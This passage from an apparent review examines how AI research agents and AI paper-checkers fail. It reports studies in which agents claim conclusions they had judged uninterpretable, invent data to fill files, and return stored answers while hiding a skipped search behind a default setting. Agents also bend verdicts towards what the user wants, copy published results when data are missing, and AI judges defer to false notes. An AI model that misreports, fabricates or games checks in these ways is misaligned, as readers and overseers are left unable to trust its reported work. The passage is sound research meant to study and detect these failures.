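In the most common failure, which occurred in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during its review but still reported the unrevised conclusion. In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could predict the energy needed to heat and cool buildings better than a neural network. The abstract opened with the result that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was 0.076, and the agent noted that more than 0.6 is typical.

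If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the simple model's R² would be

1 − 0.776² × (1 − 0.076) = 0.44,

so the winner was also worse than an ordinary network. In its review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have been a small job, but the agent did not do it, and the abstract stayed as it was.

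The 82.5% figure is uncertain. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and 85% of the failures it reported were correct. Fei and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy separately for this failure, and they treat the group it belongs to as less reliable, because deciding whether an agent has properly dealt with a flaw takes judgement. Their agents also had limited time and computing, which may have left some unable to repair the flaws they found.

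Leaving a problem unsolved is not always an error, either. In one study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method performed worse than the older one on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported the failure in its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, which is fair because the agent had no time limit. But readers of that paper learn the true result, unlike readers of the building-energy abstract.

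Other evidence points to more honest reporting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the researchers read all the code the agents committed and the raw record of model calls. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as deceiving the grader into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, though some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too soon was also a kind of shortcut. Two case studies are too few to contradict a rate from 800 runs, but they show that agents do not always overclaim.

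### Invented output

Stronger models seem to invent results less often. Qiu and colleagues report that some agents failed to get a physics simulation working and made up data to fill the required output files. Fei and colleagues studied 800 runs, 100 per model, and the judge found invented results in 3 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 and in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. In *Into the Unknown*, only two of the 135 papers presented typed-in results as computed ones, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3. Far more papers, 68, claimed work that the agent never did, but only one of those was by GPT-6 Astra.

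A reported number can also be correct without coming from the research described. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a class of equations. For one equation, the accompanying notes gave the exact solution, sin(πx), and the agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data. Its error was close to zero, so comparing the output with the right answer would not have revealed the shortcut. In another task, the agent had to search for a good way to protect a quantum computer from errors. The program it delivered ran the search only if a setting called `QEC_RUN_SEARCH` was 1. The default was 0, which made the program return a stored answer. Running the program would not have revealed this, but reading the code would have, because the comments explained it openly.

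### Which of these errors people also make

Human researchers also make wrong computations and miss anomalies. Nichols and Hull confused units and logarithms, and most of the World Bank applicants overlooked the 99s. Choosing the best of several results after seeing them is ordinary p-hacking. AI agents' errors differ in how they repeat. Claude made the same mistakes in separate sessions for Wu and colleagues, so one misreading by a widely used model could appear in many unrelated studies, as the file-order bug in the chemistry scripts did.

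Reporting a conclusion after declaring it uninterpretable is much less like human behaviour. People play down problems, but an author who wants to publish a main result they know is worthless has a strong reason not to say so. The agent in the building-energy task called its result uninterpretable in the same report that claimed it, which makes the error easier to catch because a reader only has to compare the agent's review with its abstract.

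Some of the agents in the physics tasks invented data because the instructions required a file and they had nothing to put in it. People who fabricate data, as in the Duke case, usually do it to get a result they want. Data invented to fill a file need not favour any hypothesis, so a checker who looks for suspiciously good results may miss it.

The 114 failures in 135 AI-written papers are not directly comparable to the coding errors that Brodeur and colleagues found in about 25% of economics and political science studies. The human studies had passed peer review, and their reproducers were looking for mistakes in code, while the AI papers were first submissions that could fail because of one misstated training detail. About half of published psychology articles also fail when the standard is a single inconsistency anywhere in the text. A fair comparison would put human-written papers through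 the same integrity check, but few human authors keep a complete record of every run.

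## Whether AI agents lean towards the expected or wanted answer

An AI agent can be biased towards one answer even though it has no career that depends on the result. It has learned from training what studies of this kind usually find, its prompt may reveal what the user hopes for, and it may be choosing between versions of an analysis by their scores. These influences can favour different answers. In the drug trial with the swapped arms, the **expected** result is fewer admissions with the drug. If the user works for a competing company, the **wanted** result may be more admissions. If the agent has to find the model that best predicts admissions, the **rewarded** result is the one with the highest score, whatever it implies about the drug.

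The remedies also differ. Removing a hopeful sentence from the prompt does not undo what the model learned in training, and changing the prompt or the training does not stop a search from keeping the best-scoring result.

### Expected results

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), five agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 ran simulations of a light sensor in ice and had to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light arrives. The background notes wrongly claimed that electrons produce the larger share of early light. In the agents' simulations, the share arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon was about twice as large for muons. All five agents reported this and rejected the claim.

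One of them then chose a different measurement, the spread of arrival times, and argued that the geometry of muon tracks produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at a distance of 10 metres, barely more than for electrons.

Another five agents got the same question without the notes or a suggested measurement, and three of them still reached the claim planted in the notes. They had defined "early" as the first 20 to 25% of each event's own time range. At close range, an electron event contains about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so a few late photons stretch its time range and most of its light falls in the first quarter. This definition gave an early share at 10 metres of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same events gave 0.17 and 0.37.

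This silent error fitted a plausible story about electrons producing a compact burst of light. The agents that rejected the planted claim had been told to compute the early share, while the other three had to define it themselves. Agents can reject a false expectation much more easily when they are given the right test. But the runs cannot show that an expectation caused the faulty definition, because nobody recorded what the agents believed beforehand.

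Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict the result at a distance the agent did not use, then running the simulation there. This check flagged four of the seven flawed explanations in the study, and recomputing the early share with the fixed window flagged the other three. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so these figures are not catch rates. The study's 28 runs show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

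*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models look for evidence against their own guesses. It used a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, that fit a hidden rule. The player then guesses the rule and tests the guess by proposing new triples and learning whether each one fits the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" could try 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 1-2-3, which does not. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", both triples fit it, but only the second shows that the guess is wrong.

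Across 11 models and settings, most of the triples proposed as tests fitted the model's current guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, proposed 66 triples that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted it. Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning proposed 14 for every 100. In Wason's study, people who got the rule right the first time proposed 179 for every 100.

Prompts that psychologists developed for people, such as an instruction to try a triple with an opposite property, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those averages match only the six settings in which the model reasons before answering. In the other five, the average was 19% without either prompt, 25% with one and 13% with the other.

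The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. An agent that trusts its script may similarly write tests that the script will pass. However, the game involved no data analysis, and the models tested are old by late-2026 standards.

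### Wanted results

Agents seem to resist pressure for a particular result best when the user asks for it bluntly. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents reanalysed four published political science datasets with null or near-null results. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented trying many specifications (combinations of analytic choices) as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more choices open.

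Running many specifications is good practice if the report gives the whole range. But whether the agents refused depended on how the request described the search, so a researcher could get p-hacked results without using a word that triggers a refusal.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that asking agents to favour a hypothesis changed their conclusions far more than their estimates. Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each ran 20 analyses of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Each agent ran another 20 analyses with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

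Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 with the confirmatory prompt. The hypothesis predicts negative, significant estimates, but the share of Claude Code's estimates that fit this description rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. Codex's conclusions changed much less, with 3 runs supporting the hypothesis under the neutral prompt and 5 under the confirmatory one.

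Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of Claude Code's change to rule omission, reaching a verdict without stating or applying a rule for what counts as support. Suppose the plan requires negative, significant effects on at least four of six outcomes to support the hypothesis, and only two outcomes show them. The hypothesis fails under that rule, but an agent that omits the rule can write that effects are negative for most outcomes and significant for two, and call this support. The coefficients are the same in both reports, so someone checking the code would find nothing wrong.

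In the confirmatory runs, Claude Code seems to have dropped the rule mainly at the end. Its plans contained an explicit rule in 11 of the neutral runs and 8 of the confirmatory ones, but the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fell from ten to two. Among runs without a planned rule, at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs reached a supportive verdict, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral ones. In all, 18 confirmatory runs reached that verdict, including at least six of the eight with a planned rule, and most of those did not quote the rule in the conclusion. In one run, the agent adopted a new rule afterwards and counted how many estimates pointed in the expected direction instead of how many were significant.

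The user had openly asked for supportive results, so the harm falls on readers who see the conclusion without the prompt. A milder prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis had no clear effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4. Both increases could be due to chance, and neither agent's average estimate changed noticeably. By contrast, the human teams that favoured tougher immigration laws reported somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams, −0.013 compared with −0.001 standard deviations.

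### When the data are missing

An agent that cannot compute a result may copy the one it is supposed to check. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) on 221 tasks, using the data and code from 54 papers. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report that. The table shows how often the agents did so over three runs of each task.

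| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, plus a prompt to match the paper | 70% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they tended to fill the gap with numbers from the paper. In some runs, a prompt told them to try defensible alternatives and select the results that most closely matched the published ones. Alizadeh and colleagues report that this prompt lowered Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper and the 90% from runs with it. Compared with runs that had the paper but not the prompt, the prompt lowered only Codex's accuracy. Claude Code's accuracy had already fallen to 63% when it was given the paper, so the prompt may have helped it slightly, although the difference between 63% and 70% is only two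 answers out of 30.

With the same prompt, Codex gave the right answer on 74% of all tasks, up from 65% with the paper alone. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that pressure to reach a goal made it persist through technical failures. That is plausible, since tasks left without any answer almost disappeared. But the paper contains the published results, so a right answer does not prove that the agent computed it. It would be safer to withhold the paper's results until the agent has submitted its own.

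### Whether estimates bend as well as verdicts

The immigration study suggests that agents run the analysis honestly and slant only their interpretation of the results. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, seem to contradict this. They created price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of 4.17% by the end of the period. Fourteen models analysed the data with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the effect of a merger on prices, and the other two said that the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, or that they did not.

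Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models with the neutral prompt, but their estimates fell sharply towards zero when the user wanted no increase. Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure can trade off, perhaps because a model that can analyse data in more ways has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

Two features of their scoring weaken that conclusion. First, they recorded a verdict of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If an agent correctly calculated an average increase of 1.8% over the whole period but called it no effect, they would record a fall of 1.8 points even though only the verdict had changed. Second, they divided each shift by the model's neutral estimate. A fall from 2% to 0% therefore counts as complete compliance, and a fall from 20% to 18% counts as one-tenth of that, though both are falls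 of two points. This makes models that greatly overestimate the effect look steadier than accurate ones.

Some of the computation probably changed, because Allen and Peterson also report that pressure sometimes altered the models' choice of methods. The published averages cannot show how much of the movement came from new estimates and how much from new verdicts. Recording estimates and verdicts in separate columns would show how much each contributed.

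Balani and Panda tested interpretation alone by giving a model finished statistics, so it had nothing to compute. They collected 30 responses for each combination of four kinds of result and four prompts. An AI judge compared each response with the correct reading. The table shows how often the judge found the conclusion wrong in substance.

| Result in the data | Neutral prompt | Asked for honesty | Asked to find significance | Asked for harsh criticism |
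|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Unclear, sample too small | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Harsh criticism made the model doubt a real effect almost every time. The prompt had told it to look only for weaknesses, so this partly reflects instruction-following. The 100% error rate is more surprising, because those errors went against what the user wanted. When asked to find significance in a sample that was too small, the model usually declined to claim an effect but called the result a credible null, which such a sample cannot establish either. This suggests that an agent can overcorrect when it recognises what the user wants.

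The AI judge was not entirely reliable. It often labeled a response as both having a wrong conclusion and differing only in tone, although the second label was meant for responses with a correct conclusion.

These studies partly support the claim that agents' estimates stay sound while their interpretations lean towards the expected or wanted answer. The claim fits the immigration study well, but it fails when the data are missing or when the prompt presents a search for significance as good method. Checking only an agent's code would miss biased verdicts, and checking only whether the verdict follows from the table would miss a selectively chosen table.

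### Rewarded results

A search that keeps the best-scoring run also keeps any bugs that raised its score. This can happen even if the model doesn't lean towards the expected or wanted answer, because a simple script that sorts runs by score would do the same. The AI Scientist v2 is exposed to this problem because it chooses experiments by their test scores, as described in the previous section.

Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a prediction method, each with a true accuracy of 70%. Chance moves each measured score by about one percentage point. One run in ten has a bug. Half of the bugs add five points, for example by letting copies of the training cases into the test data, and the other half subtract five. Bugs therefore don't raise the average score, and only 5% of runs have a bug that inflates the score.

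Without bugs, the best of the 20 runs would score about 72%. A run with a score-raising bug scores about 75%, so if any run has such a bug, a buggy run nearly always has the top score. The probability that at least one of n runs has such a bug is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 1 − 0.99ⁿ if a check removes 80% of the bugs before scoring.

| Runs tried | Winner has a score-raising bug, no check | Winner has a score-raising bug, 80% of bugs removed |
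|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

With 20 runs, it is more likely than not that the reported winner leads because of a bug. The check helps a lot, but trying five times as many runs cancels nearly all of the benefit. This matters for AI agents because they can do extra runs so easily. The search also discards good ideas when bugs lower their scores.

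An agent that investigates low scores but accepts high ones makes this worse, because it fixes bugs that lower the score and leaves those that raise it. Testing the winning run on new data will expose a lead that came from luck, but may not expose one that came from a bug. If the faulty code also prepares the new data, it may again let in copies of the training cases, and the score will stay at 75%. A separately written scoring program would be a better test. The report should also give the number of runs the agent tried, since a winning score is weaker evidence after a hundred attempts than after one.

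### AI reviewers and hinted verdicts

A second AI system could check the agent's work, but a hint can sway that judge too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether an agent had completed a task. The judges could read the agent's whole trace, run code and query databases. In some runs they also received a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and giving the expert's verdict, which was the opposite of the judge's own verdict without the note.

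The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the kind of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early.

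The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps, so longer investigations did not protect them. This may be because difficult cases need more steps and leave more room for doubt. On four of the five task sets, a false hint of failure did more damage than a false hint of success, so a misleading note would more often cause a false alarm than hide an error.

Adding one line that told the judge to reach its own conclusion and not defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also cut the helpful ones, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback, but the line still helps a fairly accurate judge overall. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 tasks and every note contradicts it, these rates leave about 72 correct verdicts without the line and 78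 with it. The line was written with this kind of hint in mind, so it may work less well against others.

These judges graded agents' tasks, not research papers, but the same problem could arise wherever one AI reviewer sees another's verdict. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the work is correct. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that a certain kind of error was present influenced the judge far more than a note asking it to check for that error. This suggests that an earlier reviewer would do better to pass on a list of places to check without its verdict.

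### How to test whether agents debug unevenly

These experiments all recorded what a model concluded or which evidence it sought. Unlike the World Bank experiment with human applicants, none of them used the same bug to produce an expected result in some runs and an unexpected one in others.

An experiment could give every agent the same data, with the same bug and the same wrong answer, and vary only what the agents read beforehand about similar programmes. The data would be like those in the World Bank exercise, where leaving in the 99s makes a fictitious school programme appear to raise test scores by 0.15 standard deviations. Half of the agents would read that similar programmes had raised scores by about that much, and the other half would read that such programmes had lowered scores. If the second group found the 99s more often, expectation would explain the difference.

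The same design can separate the other two influences. The prompt could state which result the user hopes for, and a scoring rule could reward either a large positive estimate or a large negative one. Combining two versions of all three influences gives eight groups. In some groups, the literature would support one result while the user hopes for the opposite, which would show which of the two has more influence on the search for errors.

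The main outcome should be whether the agent finds the 99s before it submits an answer. The trace would also show whether the agent checked the column's range, reread the data dictionary or reran the model. The number of steps it took would provide a measure of effort, which the human experiment lacked. The agent's written explanation of why it looked would be weaker evidence than the commands it ran.

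If agents differed as little as the World Bank applicants, with detection rates of 7.8% and 9.2%, the comparison would need about 6,200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 20% and 30%, it would need only about 290 per group. Either sample size is more practical with agents than with job applicants. A pilot should come first, to check whether agents nearly always find the 99s. If they do, the two groups' detection rates can't differ much, and the experiment would need a subtler bug, such as a join that attaches scores to the wrong pupils.

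The bug and the data should also be new, since the models' training data may include accounts of the World Bank exercise. The runs should cover several models, datasets and kinds of bug, because 6,000 repetitions of one task would show only how one model handles one mistake.

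## AI systems as checkers of finished papers, from 2024 on

People check surprising results harder partly because they don't have time to check everything. The teams that reran the code of 110 economics and political science studies spent 13 working days on average. An AI system that reads a paper for a few cents could check every paper, whether or not its results are surprising. Statcheck already checks printed p-values, but a language model can also read the prose, the equations and, if the authors share it, the code.

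This hope assumes that the checker catches a good share of errors, that its flags are right often enough to be worth following up, and that the paper's conclusion doesn't affect what it flags. None of the studies below tested the last assumption by putting the same error in two copies of a paper with opposite results, as Mahoney did by accident with human reviewers.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

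Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the other 35 teams, called "AI-led", uploaded the files and typed the prompts but were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

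| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the claim under test, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams (p = 0.006), while the differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

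It is unclear why teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Writing prompts may have taken time away from reading the code, but the AI-assisted teams that wrote fewer prompts found fewer errors, though that difference was not statistically significant. The teams with AI did not report noticeably more errors that did not exist, but this is weak reassurance for the AI-led teams, because many of them reported no errors at all.

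The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, so the results apply to the chatbots of 2024. By 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues could give data and code directly to agents that ran the analysis themselves. The comparison still shows that giving a competent team an AI assistant does not necessarily improve its checking.

### Known errors, from SPOT to its successors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how many known errors a model finds on its own. It introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors (about 19), and only 6.1% of its roughly 315 flags matched a known error.

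Son and colleagues counted all other flags as false alarms, because their case studies suggested that the papers were very unlikely to contain further errors. This scoring is probably too harsh, since a later audit of machine-learning papers found several small mistakes in a typical paper.

SPOT's original scores are out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a subset of 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, PAT, which splits a paper into segments and assigns agents to check each one in depth, found 89.7%.

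Jayaram and colleagues list these figures beside o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress because the older figure covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 had reached 62.6% in four attempts. Google's grading was also more lenient, and the newer models' training data may have included some of the retraction notices.

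Even so, tests on other papers suggest a large improvement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best catch rate rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly eighteen months, with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reaching 99% in July 2026. The 99% rate is for papers with one error each. Models do worse when a paper contains several, and their stated confidence is too unreliable to show which papers a person can safely skip. In October, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reported that language models had also outperformed people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%.

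Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A reader should then ask whether the authors tried other measures and left them out, but no system raised this.

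Combining different models found additional errors, but running the same model three times did not. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to catch seven planted errors in each. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct.

High scores on such tests are weak evidence that a system can catch silent errors in code. Son and colleagues excluded errors that only the data or code could reveal, and Litvak and the Google group gave their systems only the manuscript. A checker that saw only the paper about the drug trial with the swapped arms would find no sign of the swap.

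### Bugs that only the AI found

Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, did give their checkers the code. The study used 72 projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan, in which small groups of students fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to real data collected over time. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects. The agents could read and run the code, and each could raise at most 15 points per project.

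On average, each agent raised only 32 to 36% of the issues in the human reviews, and most of the points it made were not in those reviews. Several of these new points concerned silent errors. Some students had used a particle filter, which simulates many possible histories of the hidden process and scores how well the model explains the data, but had accidentally run it on data simulated from a model instead of the real data. The program printed an ordinary-looking score that did not measure how well the model fitted the real data. Other students had loaded a series in reverse order, or told the software that a year of share prices has 365 trading days when it has about 252.

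One project modelled a disease in which people who recover can lose their immunity. The number who lose it should depend on how many have recovered, but the code calculated it from the number currently infected. All four agents found this bug, and the human reviewers missed it. The code also failed to remove these people from the recovered group when it added them to the susceptible group, so it counted them twice. Two agents noticed this second bug. A third suggested a correction that would also have wrongly subtracted people who had just recovered.

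Three of the agents had a checklist of good practice, which changed what they looked for. One of them flagged about 13 of 16 projects from one semester for not comparing their model with a simpler one, which the agent without a checklist never did. But only the agent without a checklist noticed that a group comparing a disease model with and without immigration had never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so both sets of results almost certainly came from the same model. A checklist can therefore make an agent miss bugs that are not on it, which is a reason to run one agent without a checklist.

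The human reviewers raised 271 issues that none of the agents did. The largest groups were about the argument (79) and the interpretation of results (77). For example, reviewers recognised that a flat likelihood curve meant the data could not determine a parameter, not that the fitting had failed. CMBAgent's estimate of the Hubble constant needed the same kind of judgement.

Lee, Szegda and colleagues checked only selected findings by hand, so they report no false-alarm rate. In one of these, the agents were right that a method had the wrong name but exaggerated how much it mattered. The human reviewers in the study were students. Journal reviewers seldom read code, so an AI reviewer could add even more to journal review.

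### Audits of machine-learning papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. They used one model to list objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicted the text, and a second to filter out false alarms. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

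Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). To measure the catch rate, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that team members had helped write, and the checker found 60% of the mistakes. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper contains about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes.

Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor. The human checkers judged 86 to be potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. The AI had labelled 76 that way, including 62 of those 86. One confirmed mistake gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million.

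The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers do not fully explain the rise, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But Bianchi and colleagues did not measure the checker's accuracy separately for each year, so some of the rise could come from false alarms.

These checks covered the papers' text but not what their code did. In July 2026 an American company used AI agents to test the claims in papers chosen for talks at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that 92 of the 168 papers made at least five claims the agents could test. In 34 of these 92 papers, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and in only eight papers they reproduced at least 80%.

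A claim can fail to reproduce even when the paper is correct. Some authors had left out files, and four papers relied on models that were no longer available. Other discrepancies were more serious. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the model its authors released had 6.31% trained, about eight times as much. A reader could not have discovered this from the paper alone.

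### The 872 astrophysics errors

In November 2026, a project by Casey Handmer announced on X that it had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. Its website listed 872. The announcement also said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, disputed the audit's scale and accuracy. Durrett pointed out that the check on the 50,000 papers had looked for signs such as chatbot phrases, copied text and retractions, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of just 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later), an average of 1.3 "major errors" per paper.

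Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the items on papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how galaxies' share of heavy elements relates to their mass. Claude objected that the paper's simulations agreed with observations only if one mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He also found the proposed correction barely readable. It put too much weight on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid. Durrett notes that Torrey is an author of one of the papers criticising the original claim, so Torrey had no obvious reason to defend it.

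Durrett also discusses the fourth item, an allegation that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, contrary to the paper's claim. Specialists can settle that by working through the equations, but whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement. Bianchi and colleagues avoided disputes over judgement by telling their checker to report only objective mistakes.

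Torrey's examination makes the headline number hard to trust, but it can't show how many of the 872 items are wrong, because he checked only a few and did not choose them at random. Independent specialists could estimate the share that are real errors by judging a random sample of 50. If half of the sample were real errors, the 95% confidence interval for the whole list would be about 36% to 64%. This would take little work, and the project could have had it done before announcing a total.

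### Who pays for the false alarms

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 papers, 50 of which contain a serious error. It flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. That gives 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the flagged papers have a serious error. The system also misses 10 papers that have one.

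In general, if a share *b* of papers contain an error, the checker catches a share *c* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of sound papers, the share of flags that are right is

bc / [bc + (1 − b)f].

The table changes one number at a time:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Catches 99% of errors instead of 80% | about 50 | 95 | 34% |
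| Wrongly flags 2% of sound papers instead of 10% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 25% of papers contain an error instead of 5% | 200 | 75 | 73% |
| 1.5% of papers contain an error | 12 | about 99 | 11% |

Reducing false alarms makes flags much more reliable, while raising the catch rate to 99% hardly helps. The catch rate alone, which is all that several of these tests report, therefore cannot show whether a checker is useful. Bianchi and colleagues' 83% is consistent with the example, because small mistakes are so common in machine-learning papers that a flag is much more likely to be correct.

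The example's 5% is realistic in at least one field. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on a search for counterexamples to claims in recent mathematics preprints. The search found major errors, which require reworking a central claim, in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the fall, but the second figure represents only two papers. If authors and auditors use similar models, the audit will miss the same errors that the authors' own check missed, and the literature will look more accurate than it is.

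AI checkers may also raise fewer false alarms in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. With only five flags, though, the true share of correct flags could still be close to half.

If a specialist needs two hours to check each of the 135 flags in the example, the checking takes 270 hours, or almost seven hours for each real error. At $50 an hour, this costs $13,500, while running the checker costs $300 at the 30 cents per paper that Litvak paid for GPT-5.5.

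The work of separating real errors from false alarms falls to different people depending on who runs the check. When a project publishes a list of alleged errors, as in the astrophysics case, it pays for the computing but leaves this work to specialists. Researchers whose sound papers are on the list have to defend them, and readers may remember the accusation better than the reply. If a journal runs the check, its editors and reviewers do the sorting.

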